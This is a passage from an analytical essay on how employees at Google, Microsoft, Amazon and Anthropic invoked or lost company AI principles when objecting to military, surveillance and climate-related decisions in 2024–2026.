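A company can also voluntarily do what it no longer promises. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. The pause covers only releases, while the old promise also covered training. Amodei still considers stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), but he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

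Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that avoiding a loss of control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic chose to pause in November, though its scaling policy didn't require it to. Two days later, Anthropic's policy page still listed a version from July as the newest, so the company had not written the pause into the policy. Employees who want the pause to last therefore can't cite the policy to support it.

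### When an old rule stops working

Google's weapons clause dates from 2018, when a company might build an AI system to do one job, such as finding vehicles in video, and it made sense to ask about that system's "principal purpose". A modern language model has no single purpose, since the same model can draft a soldier's leave request and summarise intelligence about a target. An employee could honestly say that the army uses the model to injure people, and management could honestly reply that this isn't its principal purpose. Because the two sides can read the clause so differently, it probably needs rewriting.

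Google could have rewritten its statement more narrowly, for example by promising not to build custom weapons software. It seems to follow something like that rule in practice. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. So a balancing test can still lead Google to refuse weapons work. But employees who object to a similar project will find it hard to cite the decision as a precedent, because Google officially attributed it to a lack of resources and never publicly said it was about ethics.

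Anthropic's defence is stronger, because its old promise might have been both damaging to the company and ineffective. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, used the escape clause and argued that the extra risk was small, or dropped the promise and said why. They disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer the third choice, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They also say Anthropic gave up a way to show governments that it thought the danger was serious, since admitting to high risk in a report is unlikely to get the same reaction as pausing under the old rule.

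### What the evidence says about motive

OpenAI came closest to admitting a commercial or practical motive. It was already working with DARPA when it removed the word "military", and it said the old wording left it unclear whether such work was allowed.

The evidence about why Google deleted its weapons clause is mostly about timing. Gemini, its main AI model, began to power a Pentagon platform in December 2025, and in April 2026 Google agreed to supply it for classified work. The Next Web plausibly presents these deals and the deletion as steps in one pattern. But Google had also won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, while the clause was in force, so the clause evidently didn't stop it from selling to the military. Staff could, however, quote the clause when they objected to such work, as nearly 200 people at DeepMind had done nine months before the deletion.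 Google may have wanted to avoid more of those arguments, though it didn't mention protest among its stated reasons. Fortune noted that the rewrite came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, but that is even weaker evidence.

Competitors' conduct is the only motive that both Google and Anthropic acknowledge. Google cited a "global competition" for leadership in AI, thirteen months after OpenAI dropped its military ban. Anthropic said it wouldn't bind itself while others went ahead. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, especially those on pausing deployment.

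## Protest at Google after the weapons pledge was removed

In early 2026, Google was negotiating with the Pentagon to put its Gemini models on classified military networks. Employees who objected could no longer cite the AI Principles' clauses on weapons and surveillance, because Google had deleted them a year earlier. They turned to several alternatives, including their own expertise, a competitor's rules, a personal pledge that some executives had signed in 2018 and, in London, a trade union.

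### The April letter

On 27 April, more than 600 employees called on Pichai to refuse all classified military work, according to The Peninsula's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. A third of the signers asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

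As far as press reports show, the signers quoted neither version of the AI Principles and didn't mention "Don't be evil". They argued from expert knowledge, one of the arguments in Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's catalogue. "As people working on AI", they wrote, they knew that these systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026)). They also felt that their "proximity to this technology" gave them a responsibility to prevent its most dangerous uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026).

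The signers came closest to citing a company value in a sentence that begins "We want to see AI benefit humanity", quoted in The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). Google's 2018 principles had a similar aim, but the signers expressed it as their own wish, not as a promise Google had made.

The signers mainly argued that Google wouldn't know what the military asked Gemini to do on a classified network, or how it used the answers, because such a network has no connection to the public internet. They wrote that harmful uses could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", so they wanted Google to reject all classified work. That would have ruled out harmless work too, such as scheduling repairs for a secret unit. Alex Turner, the DeepMind research scientist who later resigned, thought this was the wrong line to draw but signed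 because he thought it "better than no line at all" (*Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner, 2026).

Quartz (2026) reported that the signers also asked Google to disclose its current defence contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees. The Dragonfly protesters had asked for much the same in 2018. Like the Maven protesters, the signers warned of damage to Google's reputation and business, according to Harici.

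### What Google signed

According to Turner, the first reports that Google had signed the contract appeared on the same day as the letter. He learned of the signing from a group chat at 11:45 that night, and says Google never announced it internally.

The contract's "any lawful use" terms let the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". In a sentence quoted by Turner, the parties also agree that Gemini "should not be used for" the purposes that worried staff most: mass surveillance inside the United States, and autonomous weapons that humans don't properly supervise and control. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that this sentence doesn't oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Google also agreed that it has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and that it will help adjust Gemini's safety settings and filters when the government asks.

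An intelligence office could buy phone location records from a data broker and ask Gemini to list everyone who regularly attends protests. According to the experts Nolan consulted, current US law lets the government buy such data and analyse it with AI. If Gemini refused, the government could ask Google to loosen the filter. Google could cite the words "should not" to object, but it would have to help.

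Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's Pentagon contract seemed to guarantee some limits on domestic surveillance that Google's lacks. But he cautioned that OpenAI had published a smaller part of its contract, so the rest might weaken those limits.

Kent Walker, now Google's president of global affairs, responded to employees' concerns the next day, according to *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026). Nolan reports that a memo to staff said Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. A DeepMind researcher told her that the closest thing to an answer was a memo on responsible AI and military partnerships that never acknowledged the contract. This was apparently the same memo. Managers also reassured staff that Google was only selling access to its commercial models on "industry-standard practices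 and terms". Turner replied that this access gives Google no oversight if the model runs on a sealed military network, though he was guessing about how the military had installed it.

Google's managers had answered earlier protests differently. In 2018 they spent weeks arguing that Maven was "non-offensive". In 2024 Lila Ibrahim still assured DeepMind staff that the company would not design or deploy AI for weapons. By 2026 Google no longer had a published weapons pledge that it needed to reconcile with the contract, and it defended military work in general.

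### Turner's appeal to Jeff Dean

Turner's campaign had begun in January with a different target, Google's sale of cloud services to agencies within the Department of Homeland Security. He learned of the sales after officers from the department shot and killed two people. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject, so he didn't start another. He thought Google might care about losing ten people who were hard to replace, or just one, but doubted it would care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit.

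Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, who had publicly criticised immigration enforcement. At Dean's suggestion, Turner emailed Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, citing human rights and the risk to Google's reputation. None of them replied.

In late February, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Turner focused on Google's own negotiations. He asked in a DeepMind discussion channel how staff could ensure that "our AI Principles hold firm" against pressure to allow offensive military use without human control. Google had removed its weapons pledge, the clause that would have helped him most, from those principles a year earlier. More than 125 colleagues reacted to his message with a heart, and he privately asked them to sign a petition.

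About 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research signed the petition within a day or two. They addressed it to Dean instead of Pichai and asked him to do everything he could to "stop any deal which crosses these basic red lines". The New York Times noted that these lines echoed Anthropic's. The signers could show that another company had accepted such limits, but not that Google had promised to observe them. Turner later regretted that the petition, like Anthropic's rules, sought to protect only Americans from surveillance.

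Dean, however, had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner reasoned that Dean had in effect already agreed to quit if Google accepted an "any lawful use" contract. Google couldn't edit the pledge and badly wanted to keep Dean. But only Dean could decide whether supplying a general-purpose model to the Pentagon amounted to supporting such weapons. In a shorter essay for Transformer, Turner argues that a pledge binds even when keeping it requires sacrifice, and that both the 2025 rewrite and the contract appear to break this one.

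Dean did take one public step in March, when he signed an amicus brief in which AI professionals at competing companies supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner says he recruited eight of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed. He also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief for the company, as Microsoft did, but Google filed nothing.

Turner had meanwhile used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal with two prohibition clauses. The first required human control whenever the military used Google's AI to select and attack targets, except in systems that shoot down incoming munitions. The second banned using the AI to build profiles of people from bulk data unless they were already under investigation. Under the proposal, if a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask for the legal memos showing why each intended use was lawful.

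The proposal would also have given Google's staff a limited formal role in decisions about defence contracts. A seven-member board, chosen by the chief scientist, would review the contracts and could delay them by up to ten days. Google's leaders could overrule the board, but any such decision would appear in a yearly report to all AI employees. To dissolve the board, they would have to give notice and disclose any unresolved breaches it had found. Turner wanted to prevent Google from quietly weakening the board, as it had done with its principles.

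Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the board. Dean didn't take up the idea, and Turner won't describe the rest of the conversation. On 1 April Turner messaged Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They didn't reply to his first message and later referred him to members of their teams, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months. The Pentagon had given its AI suppliers until 8 July to accept "any lawful use" terms. Turner asked the two senior staff for a decision but never got one. He concedes they might have had a legitimate reason.

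Throughout March, senior managers assured Turner that Google's leaders wouldn't sign such a deal. He wrote a memo predicting that they would, citing the rewritten AI Principles as part of his evidence. When Google signed, he found he couldn't keep working, and he left in June.

Dean's signature on the brief is public, and The New York Times reported the petition. Turner is the only source for the lunch, the managers' assurances and the handling of the proposal. He says readers can't verify his account of private conversations and should weigh it accordingly.

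Fortune (2026) reported that Dean left Google in August. He was founding a start-up with three colleagues and said they wanted the fun and freedom of it. Turner accepts that nothing public connects the departure to the Pentagon, but still credits Dean with honouring the pledge. That is generous, since Dean may have left without deciding that the pledge required it.

### What the Pentagon remembered, and what Google still refused

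The Maven protest still affected Google's relations with the Pentagon years later. In March 2026 The New York Times reported, in passages that Turner reproduces, that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract in 2018 after staff protested. A former official said the employees' signatures on the Anthropic brief had added to these concerns. Some officials worried that Google might agree to broad use of its AI and then "bow out again".

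Turner therefore thinks his recruiting for the brief made the Pentagon more hesitant. That seems plausible, but the hesitation didn't last long or produce better terms. A customer who fears that a supplier's staff may force the supplier to withdraw has a reason to demand a contract that gives the supplier no veto, and the Pentagon got such a contract. But none of the reports show that officials asked for this term because of Maven.

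Google did pull out of one weapons project that year, the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest, after an internal ethics review. Its submission had been among the successful ones, but it withdrew on 11 February, a few weeks after entering. No report suggests that staff protest played a part, and Turner doesn't claim that his campaign did.

He takes the withdrawal as evidence that Google's ethics review can still stop some projects. It probably helped that the contest was for autonomous drone swarms, which reviewers could recognise as weapons work without a prohibition clause. Under the classified contract, they could examine the sale of Gemini once, but the Pentagon doesn't have to tell them about each later use. Turner asks how Google can judge that the benefits substantially outweigh the harms if it can't know what the uses are. That objection relies on the balancing test Google kept, and it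 is probably the best argument still available under the 2025 principles.

### The union drive in London

DeepMind employees in London wanted to make Google negotiate with them, so in May they asked it to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as their joint representatives. The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* reported that 98% had voted to unionise. Evidently only a smaller group already involved in the campaign had voted, because Fortune (2026) noted that DeepMind's employees in general hadn't. The unions hoped to represent about 1,000 people.

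The campaigners wanted Google to end military use of its AI, restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said the drive was about "holding Google to its own ethical standards" (quoted in Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns*). The standard they most wanted Google to meet was the weapons pledge, which it had already deleted. Staff still cited the pledge, but they couldn't accuse Google of breaking it unless the company restored it.

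On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Chadfield later complained that management had left the talks to its human resources and labour relations staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". Google said it had listened to the union's supporters and opponents and acted in good faith.

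Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that decides such disputes. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, whose result Google would have to respect. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that about 1,200 employees would vote soon. No committee decision had been reported by then.

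Even if the unions win recognition, Google may not have to discuss its military contracts with them. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind argues that employees can negotiate over issues such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts the company signs. The law largely supports this. When the committee orders an employer to recognise a union, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to add other issues. The unions could still raise the weapons pledge, but they would need another source of pressure to get an answer.

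The right to refuse work looks more achievable than a restored pledge because it concerns employees' own duties, and Google could write it into their individual contracts, which courts can enforce. An engineer could then decline to build a targeting tool without proving that the tool broke a company principle. Google could still assign the work to someone else, as at the company in Widder and colleagues' study that let staff opt out of military software.

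A change in British law has also made it easier for unions to reach Google's staff. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November, after unions gained a legal right to enter workplaces, Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices.

### The resignations

When he published his essay, Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the Pentagon contract. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, said that "management has lost its moral compass". This criticism of Google's leaders doesn't depend on any published text.

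Sofia Liguori resigned later, after trying for more than a year to change the company from inside. She was a DeepMind research engineer in London who worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. In August 2025 she returned from maternity leave and wrote to her team about Google's cloud contract with Israel. "How can we do AI for good, and not even talk about Project Nimbus?" she asked, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

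Liguori tried to hold her colleagues to their team's stated purpose of finding ways to use AI for good. She asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide", citing a policy against aggressive language.

The DeepMind engineer signed the April letter and stopped working when Google's Pentagon contract became public, using sick leave and holiday until she formally resigned on 20 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her farewell letter, in which she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society". Google's balancing test calls for the same kind of judgement. She reached the opposite conclusion to Google's, but the test gave her no way to make the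 company defend its position.

Liguori's resignation did help to loosen a lifetime ban on disparaging the company in DeepMind's employment contracts. She made the terms public when she left. Other researchers protested that the clause could silence warnings about AI risks, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against former employees who criticised Google, Breese reports. Google also said it would ease the terms for new hires.

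Google backed down after someone took a personal risk and the press reported the terms, as OpenAI had over its exit agreements in 2024. Liguori also told Steinhorn that she had found no other leading AI company with a clause as strict. That made it hard for Google to defend the clause as industry practice, which was how it had defended the Pentagon contract.

### Lost leverage or lost wording

In 2018 Google decided not to renew the Maven contract after thousands of employees signed a petition. In 2026 it went ahead with the classified contract, although about 1,000 had signed the letter by early May, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan. Current and former employees told her that staff had lost leverage. Laura Nolan blamed layoffs and the closure of internal forums. She also said that technology companies want to redirect money to AI and think it may even replace engineers.

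The DeepMind researcher's account supports the point about forums. The researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the contract, and some hadn't heard of the letter. Maven, by contrast, had come up at every weekly company meeting.

The timing also suggests that the rewording wasn't the main cause. The weapons and surveillance rules were still in place when nearly 200 DeepMind employees quoted them in 2024, but Google kept the contracts the employees objected to. It had fired protesters that spring, and other activists as early as 2019. The rules had therefore lost much of their practical force before Google deleted them.

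Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, and the government had punished Anthropic for holding out. Turner believes fear of the Trump administration was part of why senior people at Google and elsewhere did so little. Maven, by comparison, was a small contract that Google could drop without expecting the government to retaliate against the rest of its business.

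Some DeepMind employees evidently still had plenty of bargaining power. The people Steinhorn interviewed said DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, that the company worries about losing them, and that it hasn't had layoffs in years. Dean said that Pichai tried over several meetings to persuade him and his colleagues to stay. But few of them used this power against the contract. One reason, Turner suggests, is that Google could break up a group threatening to quit by offering large retention bonuses to a few members. The rest, unsure who would hold firm, might then give up.

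Public and employee pressure could still force a company to respond in the same political climate, as it did at OpenAI. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal in February, after publicly supporting Anthropic's limits. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Nolan reports that Sam Altman then apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI's critics could cite a position the company had just taken, while Google's critics were citing a promise it had withdrawn a year earlier. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI signed within hours of the government's move against Anthropic and attracted far more publicity.

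If the weapons clause had still been in force, Google could have argued that injuring people isn't Gemini's principal purpose. But employees could have replied that Google dropped its bid for the JEDI cloud contract in 2018 because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. Google had even less assurance in 2026, under a contract that gave it no veto. The clause had achieved little in 2024, so it probably wouldn't have made Google refuse the contract, but Walker would have found it harder to answer staff without discussing weapons.

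## Staff appeals to stated values at Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic

In February 2025, more than a dozen Microsoft employees used an internal forum to ask senior leaders whether the company was violating its stated principles on human rights and harmful uses of AI, according to Biesecker (2025), in *Microsoft hit with worker protest over its sale of AI*. The Associated Press had just reported that the Israeli military used AI models from Microsoft and OpenAI in a programme that selected bombing targets. Google deleted its weapons clause that same month, but Microsoft has kept its principles, so its case shows how much staff can do with principles that their employer hasn't withdrawn.

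### No Azure for Apartheid

The campaign had begun in May 2024, when a group of Microsoft workers launched a petition named after Azure, the company's cloud service. The demands, set out in No Azure for Apartheid's *Microsoft*, included ending every Azure contract with the Israeli military and government. The group also wanted an independent audit to check Microsoft's ties to Israel against the Geneva Conventions, United Nations principles for business and "Microsoft's own Human Rights Statement". It cited Microsoft's withdrawal from apartheid South Africa in 1986 as a precedent.

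Microsoft's human rights statement supports the demand for an audit better than the demand to cancel everything. It commits the company to continuous "due diligence", which means looking for and addressing harm that its products or customers may cause, so an employee can fairly ask to see the results. But Microsoft did not promise never to sell to an army at war.

Microsoft fired two of the organisers, Abdo Mohamed and Hossam Nasr, in October 2024, hours after they held a lunchtime vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters. In February 2025 it ejected five workers from a meeting because their T-shirts spelled out "Does Our Code Kill Kids, Satya?", a question for its chief executive, Satya Nadella. In April two employees interrupted the company's 50th anniversary event. Microsoft fired one and made the other, who had already resigned, leave five days early. A termination letter accused one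 of them of misconduct "designed to gain notoriety", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft workers say they’ve been fired after 50th anniversary protest* (2025). As with Google's sit-ins, the company objected to the disruption and so didn't have to discuss the contracts.

On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that it had reviewed the use of its technology in Gaza after hearing concerns from employees and the public, and had hired an outside firm to find further facts. Employees had therefore won informal standing to raise such concerns. Microsoft said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, and that it believed it had kept its human rights commitments. It added that its terms of service bound Israel's defence ministry like any other customer, but admitted that it couldn't see what customers did with its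 software on their own servers.

On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, and said its standard terms prohibited such use. Later that month seven protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The New Arab's *USA* (2025) reports that the company fired four employees, including two who had joined the sit-in, over that month's protests.

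On 25 September, Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the defence ministry. The review had found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's account, including records of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

### What moved Microsoft

The Guardian's reporting was probably decisive. Staff had campaigned for fifteen months, and Microsoft's first review had cleared the company, but Microsoft acted seven weeks after the article. Smith thanked the newspaper, explaining that some of its sources were outside Microsoft and knew things the company couldn't look up without opening a customer's files.

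*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the business and human rights research institute IHRB, also concludes that journalism and the legal review that followed, rather than internal criticism, triggered the decision. It suggests that the first review failed partly because employees in Israel who knew about the project concealed it. If so, the protesters in the United States were quoting the right text but lacked the facts to show a breach.

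Microsoft could act under its terms of service without deciding whether the war was just or admitting that it had broken its own human rights statement. It only had to decide whether a customer had used its storage for something the terms prohibited, and it could enforce that decision by switching the service off. DeepMind's managers had also pointed to terms of service when staff objected to Google's contract with Israel. Microsoft's decision shows that such terms can work as a safeguard, but they had been in force all along, and employees had no power to invoke them.

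Legal risk may also have mattered. According to IHRB, Microsoft was alarmed that storing the data in Europe exposed it to European privacy law.

Some campaigners give the staff more credit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, lists worker organising among the pressures that worked, alongside journalism and civil society (EFF). The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, called the decision "a major achievement for Microsoft employees" in *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, though it also mentioned a proposal that 60 shareholders filed in July.

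The best argument that staff had influence is that their questions helped prompt the May statement. Microsoft had then said publicly that it kept its human rights commitments and that its terms bound the ministry, so it couldn't easily tell the Guardian that stored phone calls were a matter for the customer. The protests also made it likely that thousands of employees would read whatever Microsoft said next.

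Microsoft granted much less than the group had asked for and kept its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity. GeekWire, citing the Guardian, reported that Unit 8200 had apparently moved the data out of the country within days of the article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud.

The consequences continued into 2026, when the head of Microsoft Israel left after an internal investigation into its work with the ministry, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. In June, Microsoft promised in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that it would do better human rights checks before it signs national security contracts.

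Microsoft also described a new reporting channel, Trusted Technology Review. Employees who think a project may violate company policy on developing or deploying technology can report it, anonymously or by name, and a dedicated group follows up. This is a step towards procedural standing, but Microsoft didn't promise to hold up a contract while the group looks into a complaint, or to give the employee a ruling.

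### The vigil and labour law

In July 2026, National Labor Relations Board lawyers advised the agency's Seattle office that the 2024 dismissals of the two organisers were lawful (*Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)*, 2026). They reasoned that the vigil was meant to change Microsoft's dealings with Israel, raise awareness and collect money for relief, not to improve anyone's working conditions. One side argued that the contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, then its finances and eventually employees' pay, but the lawyers found this link too remote.

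They also cited precedents under which the law doesn't protect efforts to influence a company's "ultimate direction and managerial policies". That exclusion would cover most protests in which staff quote a promise about weapons, surveillance or human rights. The memo is advice to a regional office, not a ruling by the board, but it included an instruction to dismiss the charge unless the workers withdrew it.

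The petition contained one workplace demand, that Microsoft protect pro-Palestinian speech on its internal platforms, but the invitation to the vigil only linked to a page that linked to the petition. Labor Relations Update's *When is a protest in the workplace not a workplace protest* (2026), written by employers' lawyers, concludes that a workplace demand has to be a genuine objective of the protest itself. Organisers who put such a demand in the invitation would have a better claim for now, but the agency's general counsel intends to argue for a stricter rule when she gets the chance.

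According to the memo, the worker who filed the charge faced no action from Microsoft for helping to launch the campaign or circulate the petition. Microsoft fired the two workers after they ignored repeated requests to move the event off its property.

### Amazon's climate pledge

Amazon employees cited no company value when they wrote to the chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in June 2018. In the letter, which Gizmodo reprinted, they demanded "a choice in what we build" and asked Amazon to stop selling its facial recognition software, Rekognition, to police. They also asked it to remove Palantir from its cloud, because US immigration authorities relied on Palantir's software for deportations. They appealed to UN guidelines on refugees and to the history of IBM, whose machines had helped the Nazis.

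More than 450 people had signed the letter by October, according to The Sociable's *450 Amazon employees tell Bezos to kick Palantir off AWS* (2018). By then, an anonymous employee was publicly repeating the demand about Rekognition. Amazon didn't begin its one-year pause on police use until 2020, after the murder of George Floyd.

In November 2025 Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, an internal group, published an open letter to chief executive Andy Jassy that quoted Amazon's commitment to reach net zero carbon emissions by 2040. The signers wrote that annual emissions had instead grown by roughly 35% since 2019, and that data centres for AI would move the company further from that goal.

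A target like this is easier to check than an aim such as benefiting society, because anyone can compare it with reported emissions. But Amazon's target isn't due until 2040, so until then management can accept every figure in the letter and reply that the reductions will come later. The signers tried to prevent that reply by asking for a detailed, published path to the target.

The Amazon employees also asked the company not to supply AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation, but they had no comparable Amazon principle to quote on those subjects. They accused AI companies of being "willing to abandon any principles they claim to have". They also asked for working groups of non-managers with a real say in whether and how their departments use AI. Like the Dragonfly protesters at Google, they wanted to take part in decisions as well as change policy.

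The published letter lists 1,235 employees by job title, without names. Amazon employs about 1.53 million people, according to Fortune (2025), so fewer than one in a thousand had signed. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 members of the group were still calling for limits on Amazon's AI data centres, which suggests they hadn't obtained the plan they wanted.

Amazon makes promises about human rights, and No Tech For Apartheid, a campaign that includes Google and Amazon workers, urges both companies to "walk their talk" on them (No Tech For Apartheid). But published values give nobody informal standing to contest a decision if management feels free to ignore questions about them. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked Amazon about its work for Israel, the company "failed to even acknowledge our request".

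### Anthropic's two limits

At Anthropic, management rather than staff invoked the company's stated limits, against a customer, the Pentagon. The Pentagon had awarded the company a $200 million contract in July 2025, and its AI model, Claude, was soon widely used on classified networks. Anthropic excluded two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, through both its contract terms and safeguards built into Claude, according to Fortune (2026). In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" terms instead.

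Anthropic's chief executive refused on 26 February to remove the safeguards. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the government had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use emergency production powers to force the safeguards' removal. He replied, "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request."

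Amodei defended narrow limits. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work and wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He objected to them because current AI wasn't reliable enough, so better technology could end that objection. He opposed domestic surveillance on principle. Limiting Claude to lawful uses would not have prevented the surveillance he feared, because the government can legally buy bulk data on Americans and analyse it with AI.

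As a result, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. By April, Anthropic couldn't take Pentagon contracts, and defence contractors couldn't use Claude in their Pentagon work, though they could use it elsewhere (MeriTalk). Anthropic's lawyer told an appeals court that the label also damaged the company's reputation and might lead to wider exclusions.

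The courts have split over whether the government acted lawfully, because it issued two designations under different statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin struck one down in California, ruling that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked that court to reconsider.

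The government's lawyer warned the appeals court of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). A supplier that keeps its published limits may seem risky to a customer because it might add more. Some Pentagon officials had similar doubts about Google because of Maven.

### What Anthropic's staff could quote

Employees who supported the two limits did not need to quote them to management, which was already enforcing them. The dispute shows that a company will sometimes accept a large loss to keep a stated limit, but not that its employees could have forced it to.

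Anthropic employees who wanted stricter rules found less support in the company's published statements. Amodei listed operational planning among Claude's accepted military uses, and IHRB writes that the military used Claude in lethal operations before its relationship with Anthropic broke down. An engineer who objected to that use couldn't show that it crossed either of the company's two red lines.

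A better test is the promise to pause development, which Anthropic dropped on 24 February, citing its competitors. Two days later it kept its military limits, although xAI, a competitor, had accepted the Pentagon's terms. An employee could reasonably ask why competition justified dropping the promise but not the limits. Management could answer that the limits put its government business at risk, while Anthropic might lose its place among the leading developers, and so its influence over safety, if it paused development.

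One former employee appealed to Anthropic's values in public, though not to its policy on pausing. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards, resigned on 9 February with an open letter. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is for him and the organisation to let values govern actions. The letter is weak evidence of staff holding Anthropic to a published commitment, because Sharma didn't name a commitment the company had broken and he wrote the letter two weeks before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

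### Borrowing a rival's limit

On the day Amodei refused, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). The next day, as the Pentagon's deadline approached, more than 300 Google and 60 OpenAI employees had signed. The total neared 1,000 after the government labelled Anthropic a risk (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

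The signers thought the Pentagon was frightening each company with the prospect that another would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter*. Without that knowledge, Google and OpenAI might both accept the terms for fear of losing the work for nothing, even if each would have refused had it known the other would too. Anthropic's public refusal showed where one competitor stood, and the letter was an attempt to find out about the others.

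A rival's limit can help dissenters in other ways. It gives them wording that a company has already put into a contract, so managers can't easily say that no supplier could work under such a rule. It also weakens the argument, familiar from Maven, that a less scrupulous competitor will do the work anyway. Staff with scarce skills can also point to another place they could work. But a rival's limit doesn't let them accuse their own employer of hypocrisy, because their employer hasn't promised anything.

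In response to the dispute, Sam Altman wrote to OpenAI staff on the evening of 26 February that the company had "long believed" AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and called these "our main red lines". He said in the memo, published in Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, that he was seeking a Pentagon deal that fitted those principles. OpenAI hoped to enforce them partly by keeping its models in the cloud rather than on devices such as weapons, and by having researchers with security clearances track how the military used the models.

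Altman announced the deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. By then, nearly 100 OpenAI employees had signed the joint letter, The Atlantic reported (Hvylya). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, resigned over the agreement, objecting to surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation (Fortune (2026)). Critics could compare it with Altman's memo as well as Anthropic's limits, and he soon apologised for the deal.

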